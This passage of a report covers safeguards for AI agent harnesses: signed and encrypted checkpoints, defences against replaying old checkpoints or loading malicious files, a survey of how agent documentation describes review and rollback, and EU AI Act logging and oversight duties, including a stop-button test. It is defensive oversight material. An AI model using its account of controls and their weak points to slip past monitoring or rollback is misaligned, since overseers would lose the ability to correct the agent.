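| Tampering | Someone changes the recipient of an approved payment. | The harness signs each checkpoint and refuses one whose signature does not match. |
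| Secrets in saved state | A backup contains the password for the accounting system. | A separate service holds passwords, and the harness encrypts checkpoints and deletes them on schedule. |
| Unsafe loading | Opening a stored file runs a program hidden in it. | The harness stores plain data and checks its structure before using it. |
| Stale permissions | A restored agent regains access that it lost yesterday. | The checkpoint names a permission, and the harness looks up whether it still exists. |

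The signing key must be kept where neither the agent nor the storage service can reach it. A valid signature doesn't prove that a checkpoint is the right one, because an attacker could put back an old but genuine copy from before a correction. The harness can prevent this by comparing the checkpoint's number with the audit log and accepting an older checkpoint only if the log contains an authorised rollback.

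Encrypting checkpoints achieves little if the audit log repeats the same secrets in plain text. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for identifiers, so that someone with the key can confirm a match without the log storing the value. The full text of approvals and requests goes into an encrypted store with restricted access. If a note in long-term memory came from a conversation, the harness has to keep that part of the conversation until it deletes the note.

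Some storage formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run when a program loads them. Formats such as JSON contain only data, but damaged or malicious data can still cause harm later. In all 40 live runs where Khan submitted a damaged checkpoint to LangGraph, the failure appeared only when something later tried to read the checkpoint.

Files need their own checks. When Inspect restores a sandbox, it writes only to the directories it saved. It rejects special device files and links to files outside those directories. It also removes any shortcuts in the new sandbox that could redirect a restored file elsewhere.

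### What published descriptions leave out

Someone choosing an agent product will usually see its documentation before they can test it. Shi and DiFranzo examined such descriptions in 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They use "checkpoint" to mean a pause or review before a consequential action, not saved state. They counted a mechanism as recovery only if it undid, offset or otherwise repaired an external effect, so retrying the task alone did not qualify.

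| Function | Clearly described | Partly | Unclear | Visibly absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Placement of checkpoints | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independence of the validator | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Three rows each omit one source because the function did not apply to it. The large "partly" column contains sources that mention human review or rollback without explaining when the review happens or which effects the rollback can undo.

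Agents may have these controls despite the low counts. A paper about a new planning method has little reason to describe a company's refund process, and a vendor may keep its controls private. The 63 sources also do not represent 63 separate products, and Shi and DiFranzo chose sources that described their software in detail. Nobody measured whether a second person would have classified them the same way. The counts do show that a reader of these sources usually cannot tell where a run pauses or how someone would repair a wrong action, so a buyer has to ask the vendor or run the tests.

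The last row concerns people who never used the agent. A supplier who receives a wrong e-mail cannot see the harness's log. If each e-mail includes a reference number and the name of someone to contact, the supplier can dispute the e-mail, and the company can find the matching record without showing the supplier the rest of the run.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Articles 12 and 14 of the EU AI Act will require logs and human oversight for high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that fall into this category, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that enters supplier invoices normally would not.

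Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

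*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the times of each use and the people who verified a match. It does not require an append-only log or prohibit one that the agent can edit.

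Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not specify how much the log must record about the people involved. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from how people exercise oversight. No standard has settled this. A cautious company would also record what the supervisor saw on the approval screen and who was responsible for the decision.

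The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks and autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and remain aware that people tend to rely on it too much. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

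The overseers must also be able to stop the system in a safe state. A tester can check this by pressing the stop button when the mail server has received a request to send an e-mail but has not yet answered it. The harness passes if it sends nothing more, saves a checkpoint and lists that e-mail's outcome as unknown.
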